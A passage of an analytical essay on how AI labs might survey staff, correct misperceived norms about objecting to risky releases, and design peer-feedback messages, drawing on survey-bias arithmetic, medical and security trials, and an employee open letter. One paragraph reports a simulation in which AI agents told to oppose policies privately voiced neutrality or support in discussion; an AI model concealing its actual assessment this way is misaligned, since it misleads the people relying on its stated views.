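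The survey also needs checking because it came from the Movchan Agency, a public relations firm that could gain publicity from a shocking statistic. Three months earlier, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, had found that Movchan was pitching stories to journalists in the names of publicists who didn't exist, some of them with AI-generated faces. Clients told her that they hadn't known about this. This doesn't prove that the survey is wrong, but because Movchan has invented staff, it needs to show more evidence than most firms that its respondents are real.

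Even if the figure is accurate, it may not be unusual, since it is close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found among employees in ordinary industries. The figure also can't show whether the silent people had misjudged their colleagues, and none of the results Mousicos describes measures this.

### Guesses near 50%

A lab that runs its own survey can avoid sampling problems, but it may still measure a gap that isn't real. The simplest cause is that people who don't know an answer tend to guess near the middle. Suppose 80% of a lab's staff would support a colleague who questioned a release. Half of the staff know this and answer 80%, while the other half don't know and answer 50%. The average answer is 65%, so the survey shows a 15-point gap, although nobody believes support is 65%.

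Several of the biggest errors in the NLP survey could partly have this cause, since the predictions for the first four statements in the table all fell between the truth and 50%. But it can't explain the error on explainable models, where the true figure was 50% and the average prediction was 36%. It also can't explain the errors on two statements about whether solving some important problems would require linguistic theory or expert-designed assumptions. About half of the researchers agreed with each, and they underestimated agreement by between 12 and 19 points. The predictions for these three statements were further from 50% than the true figures, so they are better evidence that researchers really misjudged their colleagues' views.

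Asking people how sure they are may not help much. The NLP researchers who called themselves completely confident were wrong by 20.9 points on average, while those who were only slightly confident had the smallest average error, 18.5 points. A lab could instead include a question whose true answer is far from 50% and which nobody has a reason to misjudge, such as what percentage of staff have a dog. If guesses about dogs are also 15 points too close to 50%, a 15-point gap on safety is weak evidence that staff misjudge their colleagues' views on safety in particular.

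Telling staff what their colleagues think might still be worthwhile if they are unsure rather than mistaken. An engineer who doesn't know whether her colleagues would support her may hesitate almost as much as one who is sure they wouldn't. But a lab that wants to know why its staff are silent should find out whether they hold a false belief about their colleagues' views or simply don't know them.

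### Vague questions and flattering answers

A survey's wording can create a gap between what staff say they think and what they believe their colleagues think, if they interpret a question one way for themselves and another way for everyone else. For example, an engineer asked "Are you worried about the safety of our models?" might think of bad medical advice and tick yes. Asked how many colleagues are worried, she might think of people who fear human extinction and guess 20%. If most staff do the same, the survey will show that most are worried but believe most of their colleagues are not, even though the two answers refer to different worries.

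AI researchers don't all worry about the same things. Ananya Karanam of University College London describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries were asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Headlines had suggested that many researchers were fixated on existential threats, but Karanam describes the answers as "a very different story." A lab could begin with an open question like this one, then base its other questions on the specific worries that staff mention.

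Small changes in wording also change who agrees. In the NLP survey, 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have agreed with a milder statement. A statement can also be so mild that almost anyone would accept it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that a strong majority of 524 machine-learning researchers thought AI safety research should be a priority, but this doesn't show how many of them would delay a product to do that research.

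A better question for a lab would describe a situation: "A test suggests that a model might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, but the result is uncertain. Should the release wait two weeks for another test?" The question that asks staff to guess their colleagues' views should describe the situation in the same words.

People may also give answers that make them look good. If 85% of staff say they would welcome a colleague's objection but only 60% really would, an average guess of 60% will look like a 25-point underestimate, even though it matches what colleagues really think.

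Fear can distort answers in the other direction. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme et al., 2026) studied a consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 44 first sessions, between 20% and 41% of people gave at least one favourable rating and later voiced a substantive concern, depending on the cutoff for a favourable rating. The interviewer may have prompted some complaints that people wouldn't otherwise have thought worth mentioning, but the ratings alone would probably have made employees look happier than they were.

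A survey method called a list experiment reduces both problems. A lab would give half of its staff three harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and ask only how many are true. The other half would see the same three plus "I would think less of a colleague who delayed a release." If the first group's average is 1.4 and the second group's is 1.8, about 40% of staff agree with the extra statement, and nobody has had to admit it. But the estimate is imprecise. With 400 people taking part, chance could easily move it by 18 percentage points in either direction. A large lab could therefore reasonably use the method to check whether direct answers are badly inflated, but it would be useless for a team of twelve.

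### Who replies

The most dangerous error is probably non-response, because it can make a minority look like a majority. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff and 300 are worried about a release. The survey interests them, so 60% of them reply, compared with 20% of everyone else. The lab gets 180 replies from worried staff and 140 from the rest. It announces that 56% of respondents are worried, and many people will remember this as 56% of staff.

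In general, if a share $p$ of staff are worried, and worried and unworried staff reply at rates $r_w$ and $r_u$, then

$$\text{worried share of replies} = \frac{p\,r_w}{p\,r_w + (1-p)\,r_u}$$

Suppose staff had correctly guessed that 30% of their colleagues were worried. The survey would show a gap of 26 points, and in trying to correct it, the lab would replace an accurate belief with a false one. An engineer who then spoke up in a meeting because she expected most of her colleagues to support her would find that they didn't.

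The bias can run the other way if worried people are afraid to answer. If 20% of 600 worried staff reply, and 60% of the 400 other staff do, only a third of the replies will come from worried people. The survey would then make a majority look like a minority and reinforce the misperception that the lab hoped to correct.

Surveys of AI researchers are very exposed to this problem. Michael and colleagues estimated that they had heard from about 5% of their target group. The United States accounted for 58% of their respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. People in academia made up 73% of the sample, and the mix of employers clearly affected some results. Overall, 74% of respondents thought that private firms had too much influence on the field, over 15 points more than they had predicted. But only 58% of those in industry thought so, so much of that gap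 might have disappeared in a sample with more industry researchers. The gap on drawing from other disciplines was more robust, since 68% of industry respondents agreed and the average prediction was 53%.

Familiarity with AI safety could similarly skew the results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that, among 111 AI experts surveyed, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If a lab's safety researchers all reply and half of its product engineers don't, the survey will exaggerate how worried its staff are.

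Unlike people who survey a whole field, a lab knows exactly who works there, so it can count replies by team and give more weight to replies from teams with lower response rates. Weighting won't remove the bias if worried people within each team are more likely to reply, so a high response rate is still the best protection. To raise it, the lab could set aside ten minutes of working time for the survey instead of just sending a link.

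Prizes may help too, because they attract people who don't care about the subject. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) describes a survey of the AI community that offered a prize draw and a spin of a wheel. Its researchers suspected that some respondents who kept their identities private had taken part for the prizes. Such people may be the ones a safety survey usually misses, but their answers are useful only if they read the questions.

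In the first example, 180 of the 1,000 staff said they were worried and 680 didn't reply. The true share could be anywhere from 18% to 86%, so the lab can't claim a majority. If 700 people reply honestly and 520 of them are worried, at least 52% of all staff are worried, whatever the other 300 think. Before reporting a majority, a lab should check that worried replies make up more than half of all staff, not just of those who replied.

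### Anonymity in small teams

Staff would find figures for their own teams the most convincing, but these are also the hardest to keep anonymous. If the lab reports that all ten people who replied in a team of twelve were worried, a manager who knows who replied also knows what each of them said.

Many companies protect anonymity in staff surveys by hiding results for groups below a certain size. That isn't enough if someone can work out the hidden result by subtraction. For example, suppose everyone in a department of 30 replies and 60%, or 18 people, are worried. In one team of 24, 50%, or 12 people, are worried. The lab publishes both percentages and hides the result for the remaining team of six. Readers who know the team sizes can subtract 12 from 18 and learn that all six are worried.

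Answers to background questions can also identify people. A lab may have hundreds of engineers, but only one who joined in 2021, works on evaluations and is based in Zurich. It is safer to ask only for team and seniority, and to combine several similar teams before reporting results. For the smallest groups, the lab could report only "more than half" or "fewer than half". That loses detail, but an engineer who thought she was alone in her view doesn't need an exact figure to learn that most of her colleagues share it.

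People also have to believe that the survey is anonymous, and it is hard to tell from their answers whether they do. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* reports that only 39 of 796 people declined to name their employer, and interprets this as a sign of trust. It may be one, but the people who trusted the survey least could simply have chosen not to complete it.

### Who should run it

Staff have reasons to be wary of a safety survey that their employer runs. Managers might see individual answers, and executives might withhold results they dislike or choose questions that produce favorable ones. An outside body could keep the raw answers on its own systems and give the company only the totals.

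Outsiders have interests too. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology, has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers therefore suspected the movement had influenced how the survey framed its questions. Whether or not that suspicion was fair, staff who already think their company worries too much could dismiss a correction on the same grounds.

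An outsider would also need the company's cooperation. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind staff in London about legally binding limits on what they may say. An employee could wonder whether answering a stranger's questions about an unreleased model would breach those limits. The lab would have to confirm in writing that staff may take part, and supply a staff list so that the response rate could be calculated.

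The independent evaluators who now work inside some labs may be the best candidates to measure staff views. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit METR had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

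Outside evaluators know what a worrying test result looks like, so they could write questions that engineers would take seriously. Within limits, they can also publish findings that the company wouldn't choose to publish. But each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, and a staff survey might need a new agreement. Evaluators also depend on the lab for access, and six people who eat lunch with the staff may recognise who wrote an anonymous comment. Their expertise is in testing AI systems, not writing questionnaires.

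A lab could avoid some of this by dividing the work. A university survey team could collect the answers and hold the data, while the evaluators helped with the questions and checked the totals before anyone announced them. It would also help to show the draft questions to a few employees who think the lab is reckless and a few who think the worries are overblown. If both groups accept the wording before they know the result, both will find it harder to blame the wording afterwards.

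## What peer information does to professional and security practice

Much of what keeps an AI lab safe is routine work that rarely causes conflict between colleagues, such as reporting suspicious emails, giving up access that is no longer needed and finishing assigned reviews. Each task takes a few minutes, and a lab can count how often staff do them without relying on self-reports. If information about peers improves practice anywhere in a lab, it should do so here.

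Researchers have used peer information to change similar routines among doctors, Facebook users and factory supervisors, often successfully, but most of their messages did more than correct a mistaken belief. Suppose staff at a lab think that 30% of their colleagues report phishing emails, when 70% do. The security team could send everyone the true figure, which would be a correction. It could compare people with their peers, for example by telling an engineer that she reported one of the last five test emails while most of her department reported four. Or it could announce that it keeps a list of who reports, which would give people a reason to report phishing emails regardless of what they think their colleagues do.

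An engineer who gets an email with her personal score learns what her colleagues do, that she is behind them, and that someone in security has been counting her phishing reports. If she starts reporting more, nobody can tell which of these persuaded her. That hardly matters for phishing, but it matters a lot to anyone who hopes the same method will get her to speak up in a release meeting.

### Letters to English doctors

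In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to 3,227 family doctors whose practices prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of the practices in their area. For the trial reported in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016), researchers identified 1,581 such practices from public data and randomly chose 791 to receive the letter. The other 790 were sent nothing, and none of the doctors knew about the trial. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which helped run it, gives the letter's key line: most local practices "prescribe fewer antibiotics per head than yours."

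Over the next six months, the practices that got the letter dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients, compared with 131.3 in the others, a difference of 3.3%. That came to about 73,000 fewer items, and printing and postage cost £4,335. The figures come from dispensing records, whereas the drinking trials relied on self-reports. The effect showed no sign of fading by the end of March, when the researchers sent the letter to the remaining practices. In April the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the letter caused the difference, but sending it to every practice made it impossible to see how long the difference would have lasted.

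Hallsworth and colleagues accept that they can't say which part of the letter worked. The letter came from the Chief Medical Officer, the country's most senior doctor, and recommended three specific actions, such as giving patients a prescription to use only if they didn't get better. Nobody had asked the doctors how they thought they compared with their neighbours, so some may already have known that they prescribed a lot and learned only that the Chief Medical Officer was aware of it.

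In the later English trial, reported in *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices*, Gold, Ratajczak and colleagues (2021) sent letters to practices whose prescribing was rising, many of which were not among the highest prescribers. The letters had no measurable effect after a year, which suggests that the ranking was important. Perhaps the letter only works on people who learn that they are far from the norm, though the two trials also differed in other ways.

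Ranking can also be unfair. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Reminder letters sent to GP practices cut antibiotic prescribing by 3.3%* quotes a warning that some doctors prescribe more because of the patients they have, and that they shouldn't feel overly criticised. Hallsworth and colleagues had adjusted for patients' age and sex, which helps but doesn't account for every difference between patients. A lab would have the same problem if it ranked engineers on how many real phishing emails they report, since an engineer who reports none may not have received any. Test emails avoid this because everyone gets the same number.

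### American clinicians after the emails stopped

In 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues published a trial of ways to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. The trial included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes the trial and its follow-up. Some clinicians got a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the clinicians with the lowest rates. Others had to write a justification when they prescribed an antibiotic, or saw other treatments suggested on screen. Some clinicians received more than one of these interventions, and some received none.

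Prescribing fell in every group over 18 months, including the control group, but it fell significantly further with peer comparison and with written justifications. The researchers then ended all the interventions and followed the clinicians for another year.

| Group | Inappropriate prescribing at the start of the follow-up year | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
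| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Only the peer comparison group was still significantly below the control group. The gap had shrunk from 9.4 percentage points to 5.5, although these are raw figures for overlapping groups, because some clinicians had several interventions at once.

Requiring a justification is the closest intervention here to pure monitoring, since clinicians have to explain their decisions in writing that someone else might read. Its effect also faded fastest. That fits the idea that people behave better while they feel watched, whereas a comparison gives them a new standard that they keep. The researchers similarly suggest that careful prescribing may have become part of how clinicians saw themselves. But they also offer a more mundane explanation, that clinicians soon notice when a prompt disappears from their screens but may not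 notice that a monthly email has stopped.

Debra Goff, an expert on antibiotic use who wasn't involved, put the lasting effect down to competitiveness and to being watched. "No one wants to be a 'low performer,'" she told CIDRAP. If she is right, the emails worked as a ranking, and correcting beliefs had little to do with it. The choice of comparison supports her. The emails showed clinicians how the best of their peers did, so a clinician could have had a perfectly accurate idea of what was typical and still learned that she was well behind. (Comparing people with the best also avoids telling most of them that they can relax, as the electricity notes in San Marcos did.)

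The effects of peer comparison don't always last this well. At 31 clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system, doctors got an educational session and then monthly feedback until the funding ran out in October 2018. According to *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, they prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits for these illnesses before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after, so nearly half of the improvement was lost.

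*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the pilot for Meeker's trial, reports that prescribing for infections that antibiotics don't help fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the fall had no significant relationship with any of the three interventions. All the clinicians had first taken a course on prescribing, and the course, the study or some wider change at the time may have affected them all. Without random assignment, the fall would have been attributed to peer comparison. A lab that emails peer information to everyone and then looks for a change risks making the same mistake.

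### Friends who use security features

Das, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof*, came closer to testing peer information by itself. They showed 50,000 Facebook users one of eight announcements about three optional features: alerts about new logins, an extra approval step at login, and account recovery with help from trusted friends. Seven versions mentioned the user's friends and one didn't. The plainest version, which just gave the number of friends who used such features, did best, leading 37% more viewers to explore the features. Futurum Careers quotes an example that began "108 of your friends."

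Nobody scored these users or hinted at checking up on them, so this is the best evidence here that a bare fact about peers can affect security behaviour. It is still weak evidence for norm correction. Users might have been surprised that so many friends cared about security, or they might never have thought about it and found a number about their own friends more interesting than a generic notice. Those who explored a feature also may not have gone on to use it every day.

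Messages that don't mention peers can do about as well. *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on Facebook, with an average of 622,419 users each, on getting people to turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Stressing people's own responsibility for their security raised clicks on the button by over 30%, explaining how the feature works by nearly 30%, and adding the user's name by 26.5%. A security team with room for one sentence therefore has no strong reason to use it to describe what colleagues do, although these percentages aren't strictly comparable with the 37%, because the experiments took place years apart and counted different clicks.

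Information about the wrong peers can put people off. Sauvik Das, who led the Facebook study, also found in observational data that most people were less likely to use two-factor login when more of their friends used it. His explanation, in *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis*, is that early adopters of security tools tend to look paranoid, and others don't want to be like them. He says nobody has formally tested this. In *Social Cybersecurity*, he concludes that social influence helps security tools that are visible and inclusive, and often hurts those that aren't. If only a lab's safety team uses a strict tool for handling model weights, telling product engineers that 40 people are happy with it may convince them that the tool isn't meant for them.

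Attackers also know that people follow the crowd. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment by Vishwanath, who sent 127 undergraduates a friend request from a fake Facebook profile with either no friends or ten. The number of friends had the strongest influence on whether students accepted, and those who accepted were much more likely to give up information two weeks later. An attacker could easily send an engineer a phishing email claiming that most of her team has already installed the attached update. A security team that sends real messages in that style will make the fake ones more convincing.

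There appears to be no published trial in which a company told staff how many of their colleagues report phishing. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, finds that workplace norms can spread both good and bad email habits, which makes it plausible that such a message would increase reporting. Trials of phishing simulations usually test training. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), for instance, researchers sent more than 13,000 fake phishing emails to employees during 2024. They randomly split participants into 30 groups, partly so that colleagues would be less likely to warn each other.

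That makes for a cleaner experiment, but in a real attack a company needs those warnings. Someone who shouts "don't open that" across the office may do more good than someone who quietly presses the report button, but would be at the bottom of a ranking based on button presses.

### What supervisors talk about

A lab could also focus on supervisors instead of peers. Dov Zohar and his colleagues have spent years testing whether workers behave more safely when their supervisors talk about safety more often.

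Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, tested feedback to supervisors at an oil refinery and two food plants. Workers regularly reported on a short form whether they had dealt with their supervisor in the past two hours, and what about. Every two weeks for three months, supervisors each learned what share of these exchanges had been about safety. Their managers told them how they compared with the other supervisors, showed approval or disapproval, and set goals with them.

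In the refining section of the first plant, the share of exchanges about safety rose from about 35% to 50%, then to about 70% in the four months after the feedback ended. Unsafe acts there, such as ignoring electrical grounding procedures, fell from about 20% of observations to almost none. The dairy plant improved less. Its workers still propped doors open about 40% of the time, because closing them meant stopping a cart or forklift twice at every doorway. In a lab, compliance would probably also improve least for the security rules that slow down research.

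None of the three plants had a control group, and the workers could see observers walking around with checklists. The supervisors were ranked, watched and judged by the people who decided their careers, so the results provide very little evidence about the effect of correcting beliefs. An earlier study by Zohar provides stronger evidence of causation. Minor injuries fell in 18 work groups whose supervisors received similar feedback and stayed the same in 18 groups whose supervisors didn't.

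*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) describes a study that used a gentler method and random assignment. At a metalworking company with 26 teams, students phoned workers at random moments and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor when they last spoke. Thirteen supervisors then had two private sessions, six weeks apart, in which a graduate student showed them their team's answers next to the average for other supervisors. The student gave no advice, but pointed out differences between what a supervisor had meant to convey and what the workers had heard. Workers under the other 13 supervisors were phoned too, but those supervisors got no feedback until the study was over.

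By the second round of calls, workers' ratings of how much safety mattered to the supervisors who got feedback had risen from 1.84 to 2.78 on a three-point scale, and their ratings of how much speed mattered to them had dropped from 2.27 to 1.41. Outside safety inspectors, who didn't know which supervisors had received feedback, raised their average score for those supervisors' teams from 6.0 to 7.8 out of 10. The other teams' average went from 6.2 to 6.1.

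The size of that effect is uncertain because the study had only 26 teams. (The published teamwork ratings are also odd, with an average as low as 0.77 on a scale whose lowest score was 1, but the inspectors' scores don't depend on them.) Even so, this is one of the most useful results for a lab, because the feedback corrected supervisors' false beliefs about how they came across. A release lead who asks "Any concerns?" while glancing at the clock may sincerely think that she has invited objections. If an outsider tells her that eleven people thought she seemed to want to finish early, she learns something that a survey of the engineers' private worries would not have told her.

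### Which lab practices resemble the tested ones

The table sorts the main trials by what their messages could have done.

| Trial | Corrected a belief about peers? | Ranked people? | Showed that someone was watching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallsworth and colleagues | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Meeker and colleagues, peer comparison | Possibly | Yes | Probably |
| Das and colleagues | Possibly | No | No |
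| Zohar and Luria | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Zohar and Polachek | Possibly, but mainly about how they came across | Mildly | Mildly, since the results stayed private |

No trial has a clear yes in the first column because none first established that people were wrong about their peers. The evidence is strongest for telling people who are well behind their peers where they rank, preferably in a message from someone they respect, and for giving supervisors private feedback.

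The antibiotic letters best fit lab tasks that everyone does at a measurable rate, such as finishing security reviews on time or removing old access rights. A head of security could write to the slowest fifth of teams, tell them that 80% of teams are faster, and suggest a couple of easy fixes. The Facebook result is most relevant to optional tools that people have overlooked. If a lab wants managers to take security seriously in daily conversation, it could copy Zohar and Polachek's method almost exactly.

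A lab that shows staff how they compare with their peers should expect modest gains, and it should watch for people who improve their numbers without improving their work. An engineer who learns that she reviews more slowly than her peers can catch up by reviewing less carefully. When doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after peer feedback, Hallsworth and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had cut only the prescriptions that patients didn't need, though the reduction was concentrated in the types that doctors often prescribe unnecessarily.

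Often a lab can enforce a practice by changing a setting and doesn't need to persuade anyone. Several universities have made two-factor login compulsory, and Golla and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes the average user tens of minutes a year. They also note that Google gave its staff physical security keys in early 2017, and by mid-2018 reported no successful phishing attacks on more than 85,000 employees. Peer information is for practices that a lab can't enforce this way.

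Success with phishing reports or overdue reviews would be poor evidence that peer information could encourage staff to challenge a release. When people know that someone is watching, they do more of what they think the watcher wants. The security team wants phishing reports, but the people watching a release meeting may want the model out on Friday. In that case, the same pressure that makes an engineer report a suspicious email will make her keep quiet about a worrying test result.

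Ranking people against their peers doesn't transfer to AI labs either. A doctor can safely assume that fewer unnecessary antibiotics would be better, but there is no right number of objections to a release. If a lab told its engineers that they had challenged fewer launches than 80% of their peers, some of them would raise trivial objections, and the lead would learn to ignore serious ones too.

The tested acts also placed little burden on anyone else. Zohar and Luria made a point of showing senior managers that the extra talk about safety had not reduced output, which probably helped to win their support. An engineer who asks for two more weeks of testing can't give managers the same assurance, because she is asking for a delay.

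## Writing and publishing the correction

Suppose an AI lab has run a careful survey and found a misperceived norm. Of the 60 people who work on its releases, 48 say they would think well of a colleague who asked for a delay over an uncertain test result, but the average guess is that only 29 would. The lab now has to turn this into a message of a few sentences and decide who sends it and who reads it. Nobody appears to have tested different versions of such a message on employees with a safety concern, so the case for each option rests mostly on trials about other behaviour and on simple arithmetic.

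### What to report

The lab could report what people do or what they think. For a security rule that most staff follow, it should report behaviour, because a count from the lab's own records is harder to dispute than opinions in a survey. But few people question releases, so an accurate count of those who do would make silence look normal. To encourage people to speak up, the lab should instead report what staff think.

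The correction could say how many people share a particular doubt, or how many would welcome someone raising one. The number who share the doubt would reassure an engineer who distrusts her own reading of a test, but it goes out of date when the model changes, and it won't help her if she is the only person who has spotted the problem. A lab that can publish only one figure should probably choose the number who would welcome an objection, because it applies to any concern, including one that nobody else has.

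The figure could cover the whole company or just the engineer's team. A company-wide figure protects anonymity, but she cares about the eleven other people in the room. If they were a random sample from a company where 70% of staff would support her, there would be about a 92% chance that at least six of them would. But they aren't a random sample, since the release lead may have hired half of them and they all have the same deadline, so she would be right to be less confident than that. A figure for everyone who works on releases is a reasonable compromise. Managers' views should appear separately, since those may be the views that worry her.

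The lab also has to choose between giving an exact figure and saying "most". "Most" is easy to remember and reveals little about individuals in a small team. But it covers everything from 51% to 99%, and staff who have read a lot of corporate announcements may assume the lower end. An exact figure is harder to dismiss, especially next to staff's own guesses. If the lab gives one, it should make clear whether the figure is a share of all staff or only of those who replied.

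### Private messages and open announcements

Choosing whether to tell people privately or openly is harder than it looks. Suppose ten people work on a release and seven object to it. Each objector will speak only if she expects enough others to object too, a number sociologists call her threshold. Two objectors have a threshold of three, two have a threshold of four, two have a threshold of five, and the most cautious has a threshold of six.

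At first, they all expect two others to object, so nobody speaks. Then they learn that seven people object. Each objector now counts six others, which is enough for all seven to speak.

In another team of ten, only four people object, and their thresholds are 3, 3, 4 and 5. When they learn the true number, each knows that three others object. The two with a threshold of 3 can speak, and the other two stay silent.

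| Others each objector expects to object | Speakers in the team with seven objectors | Speakers in the team with four objectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 (true figure) |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 (true figure) | 4 |

The middle rows matter because people rarely believe a correction completely. If the seven objectors raise their estimates of how many others object only a third of the way from two to six, they expect about three others, and two of the seven speak. Vague wording also weakens the correction. "Most of the team objects" guarantees only six objectors out of ten, so each can count on only five others, and the most cautious person stays silent.

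In this version of the example, a private email would work as well as an announcement, because each person only needs to know what the others think. In a real meeting, a person may need the others to say it. Suppose the thresholds count people who will object out loud, and the lab emails the figure to each person separately without saying who else received it. A woman who will object only if three others will now knows that six colleagues agree with her. But as far as she knows, those six still think they are almost alone and will keep quiet, so she does too. The others reason the same way, so nobody objects even though everyone in the meeting knows the figure.

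If someone reads the figure out at the start of the meeting, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Each objector can now reasonably expect the other six to speak, and if they all expect that, they all will. But even the boldest of them won't speak without three others, so they could also all wait for somebody else to begin. The announcement makes it possible for them to speak together, but they may still need a procedure, such as having everyone write their view on a card and turn it over at the same moment.

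The announcement achieves nothing for the team with four objectors if each person's threshold is the number of others who must speak up too. The two most cautious people need more companions than there are other objectors, so they will never speak. The other two need three companions each but have only one, so they stay silent as well.

A lab could deal with this by building a form that withholds each name until enough others have objected. An engineer would write her concern and tick "show my name if at least three others object". The form would release all seven names in the first team and none in the second, so nobody would be named without the number of fellow objectors she had asked for. The release lead could still read the second team's four concerns, without names.

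Open announcements have drawbacks. If the figure is wrong, everybody learns the wrong thing together, and the lab can't quietly take it back. For something people do alone, such as reporting a phishing email, there is little to gain from knowing what the others know, so a private message will do. Private feedback also seems kinder to managers who come across badly, and it worked well for Zohar and Polachek's supervisors. (An email to all staff, meanwhile, is less open than it looks, because each person can suspect that the others deleted it.)

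In a simulation, groups of AI agents got stuck in much the same way. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had groups of 20 agents discuss 100 invented policies, such as a neighbourhood phase-out of petrol leaf blowers. YS instructed 16 agents in each group to oppose the policy privately and four to support it. Across eight AI models, 64% to 94% of the private opponents sounded neutral or supportive in the discussion. Afterwards, YS asked agents from three of the models what share of the group privately opposed the policy. Their average guesses ranged from 42% to 66%, while the true share was 80%.

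YS then had one speaker admit to serious concerns and ask whether anyone else shared them. For seven of the eight models, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of the discussions. One objector usually wasn't enough to produce a rise that large, just as one wouldn't be enough to prompt others to object in a team whose lowest threshold is three.

The effect depended on what the speaker said. The line "I've spoken privately with several people who share my concerns" set off a large rise in 64% of discussions among GPT-4o agents and 47% among Llama 3.3 agents. A claim that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposition did so in only 25% and 36%, respectively. The other two models that YS tested this way rarely or never responded to either line.

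That is weak evidence for choosing "most of us" over "80%". YS detected opposition by searching for words such as "concerns" and "oppose". Each line contains one of these words, so agents that only echoed the speaker could have been counted as dissenters. The results also varied a lot between runs. With the same model and the original, weaker line, large rises occurred in 14% of discussions in one set of 100 and 3% in another. Unlike lab staff, the agents had no jobs to lose. The simulation illustrates how a false consensus can form through conversation alone, but it can't be used to estimate how many of a lab's staff would speak.

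### Who sends the message and what it asks for

In the simulation, one member of the group reported the poll figure without offering proof. A lab has to decide whose name to put on its own figure, and every option has a weakness.

Management can reach everyone, and only management can promise to delay a release. The letter that cut antibiotic prescribing in England came from the country's most senior doctor, which may be partly why it worked. But a chief executive who announces that 80% of staff welcome objections has an obvious interest in people believing that figure, and the people most afraid of managers will probably trust it least.

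Employees who run the survey themselves look more independent, but colleagues may see them as a faction, especially if they are already known for worrying. An outsider has less stake in the answer but probably knows less about what happens in release meetings.

The lab can split the correction between an outside survey team and the release lead. The survey team could publish the figure and explain its method. The release lead could then say in her own words what she will do with objections. Staff who doubt her sincerity would at least have the figure from the survey team.

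She should also tell people what to do. In Riyadh, the job service appeared on the men's phones minutes after the charts. A bare figure leaves readers to work out the next step for themselves, and it makes it easy to leave the problem to someone else, since 48 supportive colleagues sounds like plenty of people to raise it. A better message might read:

> Of the 60 people who work on releases, 48 say they would think well of a colleague who asked for a delay over an uncertain test result. On average, we guessed 29. If you ran or read any of the tests for Friday's model and something bothers you, tell the release lead or use the form by noon on Wednesday, even if you think someone else already has. She will read out every concern at the meeting.

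Publishing the figure without a request has some advantages, since it doesn't sound like an order and doesn't go out of date after Friday. But the lab could publish the figure once and repeat the request before every release.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies made some of their own views visible on a much larger scale by signing a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it once AI automates AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "pace" that work. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

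John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms." A public list of names can create this kind of common knowledge. An engineer might learn from an anonymous survey that 500 of her colleagues are worried. If she and those colleagues sign a public list, she also knows who they are, they can find out that she agrees with them, and everyone involved knows this.

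Staff could sign on the statement's website without making their names public. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) describes the signatories as verified. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user made on the day of publication, contains 867 named signatories and 267 listed only as "Anonymous" with an employer. Nearly a quarter of the signatories at that point had therefore chosen to sign without being named. The list doesn't show whether they feared their employers, the public or something else.

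A petition shows only who signed it, whereas an anonymous survey with a high response rate would have shown what the whole workforce thought. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its AI lab DeepMind. These figures are uncertain because the denominator for Google was about 10,000 people, while the signatories included at least one from its cloud business.

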